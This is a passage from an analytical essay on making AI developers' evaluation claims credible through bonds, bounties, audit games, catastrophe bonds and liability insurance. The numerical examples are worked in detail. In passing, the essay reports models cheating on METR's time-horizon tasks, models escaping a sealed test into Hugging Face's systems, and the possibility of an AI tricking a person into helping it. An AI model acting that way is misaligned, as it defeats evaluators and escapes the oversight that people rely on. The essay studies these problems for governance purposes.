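The deterrence condition used so far treats the chance of detection as fixed. In an inspection game, the inspector chooses how often to look, and that choice depends on the penalty. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse such a game between an AI model that solves problems and another that audits its answers, borrowing from the economics of crime. At the game's equilibrium,

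audit rate = gain from cheating / penalty,

honesty rate = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

At equilibrium, the size of the penalty affects how often the auditor checks claims, but not how often developers cheat. If cheating gains a developer $10 million and the penalty is $100 million, the auditor checks 10% of claims. Doubling the penalty lowers the audit rate to 5%. If the auditor earns $1 million for each catch, spends $200,000 on each audit and never raises a false alarm, developers are honest 80% of the time under either penalty. A larger penalty deters more developers at first, but the auditor then catches fewer cheats and audits less, which makes cheating worthwhile again. Agarwal and colleagues note that this equilibrium is generally unstable, so real behaviour might fluctuate around it.

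The result depends on the auditor being free to cut back on audits. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an authority that publicly commits to its audit rates in advance, and prove that a higher penalty can then only help. A bond contract should therefore fix the number of inspections as well as the bond amount, and somebody should pay for those inspections even after years without a violation.

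### Paying whoever exposes a false claim

Paying people for what they find can also keep them looking. In his Overcoming Bias post *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes replacing most criminal punishment with fines, requiring everyone to carry insurance that can cover the fines, and letting private bounty hunters collect evidence and prosecute. His later post *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* sets the fine at the harm done divided by the chance of being caught, plus the cost of enforcement. If the harm is $10 million and the chance of being caught is one in five, the fine is $50 million plus enforcement costs.

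*Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent* applies the idea to AI development, using a hypothetical Arkansas law that fines anyone who works on advancing AI $1,000 and gives the money to whoever reports them. Each new colleague makes the work riskier, because any one of them could report the whole team and collect every fine. A bounty on false evaluation claims could work similarly, since employees often know about bad results long before outsiders do.

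The essay also describes a loophole in which people report themselves and so pay the fine to themselves. If a false claim forfeited a $100 million bond and the whole sum went to the challenger, a developer that expected to be caught could arrange for a friend to challenge first and recover the money. If the challenger received only 20%, the developer would still lose at least $80 million.

Hanson also warns that if the fine is much larger than the bounty and the government keeps the difference, it may encourage violations to collect fines, and that a large bounty may tempt hunters to create violations themselves. In AI testing, a hunter might secretly train a model to perform a dangerous task and claim the model already had that ability. The contract must therefore specify how much extra training counts as fair elicitation.

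### When an honest developer loses its bond

A bond can also punish someone who told the truth. Let q be the chance that an honest developer loses its bond B, and with it the claim's value V, through a bad test or a wrong decision. Its expected payoff is

(1 − q)V − qB,

and it will refuse the bond unless this is positive. Combined with the earlier condition for deterring a liar, who loses the bond with probability p, a bond separates honest developers from dishonest ones only if

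V(1 − p)/p < B < V(1 − q)/q.

For a claim worth $100 million, the limits are:

| Dishonest developer loses bond | Honest developer loses bond | Smallest bond that deters a lie | Largest bond an honest developer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | $100 million | $1.9 billion |
| 10% | 5% | $900 million | $1.9 billion |
| 10% | 9% | $900 million | $1.01 billion |
| 10% | 20% | $900 million | $400 million |

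In the last row, any bond large enough to deter liars also drives away honest developers. If bonds were free to maintain, p would only need to be slightly higher than q to avoid this, but sureties charge fees. Suppose a surety charges 2% a year, or $18 million, for a $900 million bond. With p at 10% and q at 9%, an honest developer expects to gain only $10 million before the fee, so it would refuse to post the bond. With q at 5%, it expects to gain $50 million before the fee and could afford the bond.

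A larger gap also helps when a developer is deciding whether to do honest work at an extra cost of c. Honesty then pays better than lying if

V + B > c/(p − q).

If careful testing costs $5 million, the claim's value and the bond together need to exceed about $11 million when p − q is 0.45, and $500 million when it is 0.01.

Designers of other schemes have tried to protect honest participants. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for supply chains, takes a company's deposit only when blame is certain, mainly when the company's own signed statements contradict each other. If two companies contradict each other, neither loses anything, because the later statement may be the true one. *TRUST* (2025), a design for checking AI reasoning, fines auditors for only some of their wrong votes and is more lenient with those who have good records. If an auditor earns $1,000 for a correct vote, risks $10,000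 on a wrong one and makes honest mistakes 10% of the time, the auditor loses an average of $100 per vote when every mistake is punished, but gains $400 when half are.

But leniency reduces p as well as q. Requiring contradictory signed statements would catch a developer that reported 200 test runs when its own logs showed 300, but would almost never catch one that was wrong about what its model could do.

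### A bond on a 40-hour time horizon

Suppose OpenAI had deposited $100 million on the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon was under 40 hours. METR's three estimates were 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours. OpenAI would have kept its money only under the standard rule, which scores cheating attempts as failures and gives the 11.3-hour estimate.

Choosing a rule beforehand would settle who gets the money but not whether the claim was true. Two models that cheat whenever they can might both score about 11 hours under METR's standard rule, even if one could really do only 11-hour tasks and the other could do 71-hour tasks if it had to work honestly. Then p and q would be almost equal, and no deposit, however large, could separate the honest developer from the dishonest one.

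The outcome also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a contract took the bond only when the whole 95% interval lay above 40 hours, OpenAI would have kept its money even with the cheating attempts left out, because that interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. If OpenAI instead had to show that the whole interval lay below 40 hours, it would have lost the bond with those attempts left out. Under the standard rule, the interval ended at 40 hours, exactly at the limit.

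Even without cheating, the measurement is too noisy to settle close cases. Suppose estimates scatter around the true horizon about as widely as METR's standard interval suggests. A model with a true horizon of 30 hours would then exceed the 40-hour limit in about 29% of tests, and one with 60 hours in about 78%. For a claim worth $100 million, a bond between about $29 million and $240 million would deter the developer of the 60-hour model from making the claim, but not the developer of the 30-hour model. With true horizons of 38 and 45 hours, the chances are 46% and 59%, and the usable range shrinks to $70–117 million.

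METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer reported, so a 40-hour limit relies on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. A better contract would use tasks that take people 40 hours.

### What the contract has to fix

The following terms are invented, but they cover what the two sides would otherwise argue about after the test:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A named model, identified by its hash and tested without safeguards, completes fewer than 10 of 20 software tasks that each take skilled people about 40 hours |
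| Test | New tasks, sealed in advance, with one attempt each. If the model cheats, the evaluator closes the loophole and repeats the task |
| Elicitation budget | Eight weeks of preparation and $5,000 of computing per task. Challengers may use their own tools and a stated amount of extra training |
| Challenger | Any approved team that posts a $100,000 deposit, with guaranteed access to the model |
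| Adjudicator | Three experts whom neither side chose, on a fixed fee |
| Duration | Twelve months from the model's release |
| Amount | $100 million in escrow |
| Payee | 20% to the successful challenger and 80% to a fund for future audits |

A model that solves 30% of such tasks meets the developer's promise, but it would still solve 10 or more out of 20 by chance about 5% of the time. Over ten independent challenges, the chance that the developer wrongly forfeits its deposit would rise to 39%. The contract should therefore require a successful challenger to repeat the result on a second set of tasks, which reduces that chance to about 2%. A model that solves 70% would still reach 10 in both rounds 97% of the time.

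Writing the tasks is affordable. If three people each take 40 hours to complete every task, a set of 20 tasks takes 2,400 hours of skilled work, which costs $360,000 at $150 an hour. Thirty new sets would cost about $11 million.

Elicitation is harder to secure. Suppose the model solves 70% of the tasks with a set-up that one challenger in five finds, and 30% without it. A single challenge would expose the false claim about 20% of the time, so the bond would have to exceed $400 million to deter a lie worth $100 million. Ten challengers using different methods would raise the chance to 89%, and a $13 million bond would be enough. But if nobody finds the set-up, p is no higher than q and the bond is useless.

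An open challenge is reasonable for software tasks, but a developer cannot give every bounty hunter a model without safeguards to test whether it helps with biological weapons. Only a few vetted teams could run that test, so p would be lower.

A challenger's deposit discourages frivolous challenges, but a large one would keep out small research groups. The challenge period must also be long enough for challengers to investigate a claim. The 24-hour period in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* might be enough to check a software bug, but not to find a new way of getting a model to complete a week-long task.

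The contract also needs a rule for inconclusive tests. If a model cheats so often that the evaluator can't repair the tasks, returning the deposit would reward the developer for a model that cheats, but taking it would punish the developer for faults in the evaluator's tasks. The escrow holder could keep the deposit while the evaluator writes new tasks at the developer's expense, up to a fixed deadline. After that, the developer would get the deposit back but could no longer advertise the claim.

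Finally, somebody may try to bribe the adjudicator. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic systems for AI agents, analyses an escrow that pays out when an evaluator approves. If an interested party chooses a single evaluator who has posted no bond, the bribe only has to match what the evaluator expects to earn from future work, however much is in escrow. The paper's remedy is a randomly chosen panel whose members post bonds of their own. Suppose a false result needs approval from three members, each of whom has a 50% chance of being caught and losing their bond. To protect $100 million, each member would have to post about $67 million, nearly as much as METR raised in six months. Few qualified evaluators could pay that, so a large evaluation bond would probably have to rely on courts or established arbitrators, who have careers and reputations to lose.

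### A reason not to look

Anthropic's experience suggests that attaching burdensome consequences to test results can distort a developer's own testing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in 2023, required stricter safeguards, and potentially a pause in development, if a model reached specified capability thresholds. Anthropic replaced those commitments in February 2026. One justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that they had given the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

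In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, described "distortive pressure" on Anthropic's risk assessments. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* described this as pressure to underplay what models could do, and objected that Anthropic had abandoned the principle of not building what it couldn't confidently make safe. Karnofsky was defending a change he had pushed for, but an employee has little reason to invent an embarrassing account of internal pressure.

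A bond would create the same pressure. Suppose a developer has posted $100 million on the claim that its model lacks an ability, and there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong. Outsiders would discover the error one time in five, so the developer's expected loss is $2 million. A thorough internal test would cost $1 million and certainly reveal the truth. If the developer had to report the result and forfeit the bond if the claim was wrong, testing would raise its expected cost to $11 million. A developer that considered only the money would skip the test. It would also have a reason to restrict outsiders' access to the model, so the contract has to guarantee that access.

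One remedy is to charge less for errors that the developer reports itself. If self-reporting cost only 5% of the bond, the thorough test would have an expected cost of $1.5 million and become the cheaper choice. The discount should apply only before anyone has filed a challenge. Even then, the discount makes careless claims cheaper, since a developer could benefit from a claim for months and then withdraw it for $5 million.

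Bonds would distort testing less if developers posted them on promises they can keep by working harder. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks, because it gave teams across the company a clear goal. A developer could likewise post a bond on the testing itself, promising 500 hours of elicitation by specialists, a stated computing budget and publication of every result. An auditor can check those promises against logs and signed records, so p can be high and q low, and a developer that keeps its promises keeps its money even if the specialists find an ability it hoped the model lacked.

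## Catastrophe bonds and compulsory insurance for AI developers

A bond on an evaluation claim requires someone to decide whether the claim was true, which is hard when testers disagree about what a model can do. Some proposals avoid that decision by tying payment to harm instead. If an AI system causes a defined disaster, investors or an insurer pay, regardless of what the developer had claimed about the model.

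Disasters are usually easier to observe than hidden abilities. But under these schemes, a developer that falsely claims its model can't help with a cyberattack faces no payout until somebody carries out the attack. The schemes affect evaluation claims indirectly. People who might have to pay for a disaster want to know how likely it is, so they have a reason to demand tests and audits.

### A bond that pays after a disaster

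Outside investors are the ones who lose money on a catastrophe bond after a disaster, so despite its name it is not a forfeitable bond. Insurers mostly use these bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Artemis, a news service that follows the market, put the total outstanding at $67.6 billion in late November 2026.

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that AI developers issue them too. Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, and Gabriel Weil is a law professor. Their bond works like this:

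1. The developer uses a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that holds the investors' money in safe assets it can sell quickly.
2. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
3. If the trigger occurs, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
4. If the bond ends without a disaster, the investors get their money back.

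Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year. To that 2% they add four to six times as much to compensate investors for uncertainty, giving a coupon of 10–14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350–500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

In 2026 the insurer AXA XL obtained $67.5 million of cover through the first catastrophe bond for terrorism in the United States. Artemis reports an expected loss of 2.16% and a payment to investors of 6%, or 2.8 times the expected loss. Reti and Weil assume a higher ratio for AI catastrophe bonds, of five to seven times. At the terrorism bond's ratio, $50 million a year would buy about $900 million of cover. An AI bond would plausibly have a higher price, because AXA XL's investors could rely on an established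 model of terrorism risk and no comparable model exists for AI disasters.

The price would also vary with each developer's safety record. Reti and Weil want an independent body to combine the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research into a Catastrophic Risk Index. A developer with a poor score would pay a surcharge, and all participants would have to publish risk measures and accept third-party audits.

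The surcharge would be a weak incentive at the size Reti and Weil propose. If a poor score raised the coupon on $100 million of cover from 10% to 14%, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year. Reti and Weil estimate that frontier developers spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. If each developer had $1 billion of cover, the surcharge would be $40 million a year, which a safety team could use to argue for a larger budget.

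They also suggest that the bonds would reveal what investors think of the danger, since a failure to sell would indicate a higher risk than developers had assumed. The signal would be hard to read. A 12% coupon could mean an expected loss of 2% and very nervous investors, or 4% and calmer ones. Investors might also refuse to buy simply because they didn't understand the trigger.

### Who defines the disaster

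Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger for a catastrophe bond's payout. A court's award of damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some threshold, allows fast payment but may be a poor sign of catastrophe. Total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which company was to blame, but would spread the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them. They suggest combining triggers, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it.

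OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the choice of trigger matters. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test and moved through Hugging Face's systems for about four days, but touched no customer data. A trigger based on unauthorised access could have cost investors their entire investment even though the incident was not a catastrophe, while a payout based on damages would have had to wait for a lawsuit. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing to fund community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote.

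Insurers and policyholders can argue for years over even a familiar contract term. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a war exclusion applied to a claim of roughly $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024. Readers of Reti and Weil's essay raised harder cases, such as an AI system that tricks a person into helping it, or several developers' models working together. One reader objected that after the worst disasters, there would be no courts left to rule on whether a trigger had been met.

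Another design, the AI risk bond, lets each developer define the events that trigger a payout. Its proponents argue that outsiders can't list in advance everything an AI system might do wrong, and that investors and auditors can judge whether a developer's definition is good enough. They have today's systems in mind, so a long run of confident false answers in a setting where accuracy matters might trigger a payout.

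In their model, investors lose their money if the system's impact on the world falls to a threshold τ, a negative number. If investors expect an average impact of μ, and s measures their uncertainty, then

chance of a payout = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

Some invented values show what lowers the chance, and with it the return that investors demand:

| Average impact μ | Uncertainty s | Threshold τ | Chance of a payout |
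|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | −4 | 3.9% |
| 0 | 1 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1 | −4 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.2% |

A developer moves from the top row to the second by disclosing enough to reduce investors' uncertainty, and to the third by also making its system safer. Proponents want developers to take these steps to lower their costs. But the last row is even cheaper, and a developer can reach it just by writing a trigger that only a much worse disaster would meet.

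The proponents expect investors to demand a higher return if a trigger is too narrow. Their own formula implies the opposite, because investors lose money less often when the trigger is narrow. Investors would object to a vague trigger, which might cost them money unexpectedly, but victims, not investors, need a broad one. The auditors would therefore have to defend the victims' interests. They would rate each trigger as well as the developer's risk management, and a weak trigger would get a poorer rating. A neutral party would assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, and the design bans success fees, which should help keep the ratings honest. But a poor rating costs the developer money only if it leads investors to demand a higher return, and they have little reason to when a narrow trigger makes their money safer.

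### Putting the insurer in the verifier's place

Weil also wrote the AI Frontiers essay, republished by LawAI, that criticises letting developers choose their own verifiers. He would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, and the insurers would assess the risk each developer posed. Insurers would have to pay claims if they underestimated the danger and would lose clients if they overestimated it.

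Fire insurers provide the main precedent. In 1894 they backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment that might burn down the buildings they insured. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but Weil argues that this still works because customers don't want dangerous products in their homes. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people other than the developer and its customers, so customers have less reason to insist on strict tests.

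Under Weil's proposal, insurers would base premiums on a model's training computation, its evaluation results and how widely the developer deploys it. They would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights. A developer whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more.

An invented example shows how this could create demand for credible evaluations. Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover, and a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The insurer puts the yearly chance of a full payout at 0.1% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is false. Its expected payout is

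0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $20 million = $2.9 million.

Convincing proof of the claim would reduce that to $1 million, so an honest developer could save up to $1.9 million a year, more than the estimated minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit. With only $100 million of cover, it would save $190,000, less than the cheapest AAL-1 audit costs. If the insurer charged several times its expected loss, as catastrophe bond investors do, these savings would increase in proportion.

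But the saving also depends on the audit's quality. If an audit would expose only one false claim in ten, a clean result lowers the chance that the claim is false from 10% to about 9%. The premium on $1 billion of cover then falls by about $170,000, so the developer has little reason to pay for the audit. The insurer has a strong motive to find out what the model can do, but no better way to do so than anyone else.

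The scheme also relies on courts, because a developer that nobody can successfully sue has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of harm unless the law holds them liable for it.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed an earlier version with the government as the insurer. A developer would pay a fee, based on the estimated risk of disaster, for each training run above a set size. The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, who know their models best but would benefit from a low fee.

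Trout proposes addressing that conflict with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method of paying people for honest opinions. Respondents give their own answer and predict everyone else's, and an answer earns money if it is more common than people predicted. If respondents expected 15% of the experts to call a disaster likely and 30% did, the experts who called it likely would earn a bonus. A developer's answers could also be left out when its own fee is set.

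The fees would pay for safety research through a formula that gives more to projects with many backers. Under the standard version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five developers each gave $1 million, the government would add $20 million, for a total of $25 million, whereas it would add nothing if one developer gave $5 million.

Trout's survey rewards honesty, but if every expert wrongly believes that a model lacks an ability, they will all report a low risk and the fee will be too low. Weil's insurer would lose money in that case, which gives it a reason to test the model before agreeing with the experts.

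### Insurers are withdrawing

Insurers have so far mostly responded to AI by trying to exclude it from their coverage. A CSIS study sponsored by Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI.

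Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI, but developers also have trouble getting enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, and specialist AI policies cover at most $25–50 million per customer. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

Weil replies that the withdrawal is a reason to make insurance compulsory, since developers have little incentive to insure against disasters that would bankrupt them anyway. Weil regards the system as working if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium. But a law requiring developers to insure wouldn't oblige insurers to offer policies, and if none did at any price, it would amount to a ban on frontier development. Trout, who now works for a company that sells AI insurance, proposes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI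 Governance* (2026) that the government push insurers into a joint pool if developers fail to set up their own insurer.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, insurance law scholars whom CSIS quotes, think the worry about insurability is exaggerated. Existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature.

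Insurers' lack of information is a harder problem. A mid-2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers often couldn't tell whether a client used AI. The broker Gallagher Re concluded a year later that restricted releases and outdated public tests left the market unable to evaluate frontier models. Insurers therefore need the credible evaluations that compulsory insurance is supposed to bring about. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, similarly argues that AI insurance and independent assurance need many of the same foundations, so insurance is not a ready-made way to get more audits.

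Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also conclude that catastrophe bonds can't replace standards, underwriting and audits. Somebody has to assess the risk before a bond can be sold, and the developer knows much more about that risk than investors do.

Supporters have a partial answer. Reti and Weil propose starting with small, individually designed bonds while the index improves. An insurer can also press a developer to open its records by refusing coverage, which METR can't do. CSIS reports that Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, already requires its customers to meet a safety standard, and that outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from classified weapons tests with insurers. But existing policies cover products built on frontier models,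 and testing those products is much easier than finding the limits of what a frontier model could do.

### When insurance reduces care

Somebody who won't bear a loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point. It saves $10 million a year on average, so it is worth buying for a developer that would bear the whole loss, but not for one that is fully insured at a fixed premium. The insurer could restore the incentive by making the developer bear more than half of any loss, or by cutting the premium by more than $5 million after checking that the precaution was in place.

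The evidence on whether insurers succeed is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews studies of pollution insurance. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution made companies slightly more careful at best, and sometimes more careless. But insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. One likely reason is that insurers watch their largest policies most closely, especially those above about $100 million.

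Cyber insurance is a more worrying precedent because, like AI, it involved technology that changed quickly. CSIS describes a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements stayed shallow. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, who can then offer its newly safer clients a lower premium.

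Trout reports that after some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written report might prove negligence. The same practice would harm the credibility of AI evaluations. A liability insurer saves money when nobody can prove fault, so it may want a thorough test but not want the results published. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Trout would remove the need to prove negligence after certain catastrophes, so that insurers would gain less from hiding evidence.

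Trout also prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. AI developers would insure one another, and each would have a reason to object if another took risks. The US nuclear industry has such a mutual. Trout would forbid developers from meeting the requirement with a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive provides no outside check. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored using captives.

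### Losses larger than a developer's assets

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and a $1 billion precaution would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion, but the developer's by only 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, so a developer that considered only money would skip it.

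Insurance raises the amount at stake, but only up to what the insurer can pay. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because a disaster too large for an insurer to cover can only bankrupt it. The $500 million catastrophe bond that Reti and Weil describe would have covered about 5% of the roughly $10 billion that the NotPetya cyberattack cost worldwide. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

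One response is to make all frontier developers share the cost of any damage that the responsible developer can't cover. With six developers of the same size in the example above, $300 billion would be at stake, and the precaution would save them a combined $1.5 billion. The other five would have good reason to insist on the precaution or help pay for it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that such a rule would encourage developers to monitor one another and share safety technology.

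American nuclear law already divides accident coverage into layers. Insurers cover about the first $500 million, reactor operators together cover about $13 billion more, and the government provides a backstop. CSIS doubts that this system could be applied directly to AI. The US has about a hundred reactors in known places, while a fault in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

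Weil also wants courts to award extra damages after near misses, large enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. Trout objected in 2024 that this would be legally unprecedented and that courts' estimates would be erratic. Weil would require insurance only for harm that private insurers could pay for, whereas Trout would focus the requirement on catastrophes, because he thinks insurers do most to prevent the losses that could ruin them.

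Insurers have to price such cover from very few past events. Trout answers this objection with the example of nuclear insurers in the 1970s, who estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, those rates mean an incident every four years or every 200 years. The insurers were right to within a factor of ten, but they knew which kind of accident they were pricing. Trout's case studies show that insurers did badly when they hadn't imagined the event, as with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the pandemic. They would face the same problem with a dangerous AI ability that every test had missed.

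AI disasters would also reduce the value of investors' other holdings. Ordinary catastrophe bonds attract investors largely because events such as a Florida hurricane have little effect on the stock market. A major AI disaster would probably send technology shares down just as the bondholders lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors in the bonds also bet against those shares.

That protection could be expensive. If shares fell 30% in a disaster, an investor with $100 million in the bond would need to bet against about $333 million of shares to cover the loss. If those shares normally returned 4% a year more than safe assets, the bet would cost about $13 million in an average year, roughly the whole coupon. Options that pay only in a crash might be cheaper. Otherwise developers would have to offer a higher coupon or sell the bonds to investors who already expected technology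 shares to fall.
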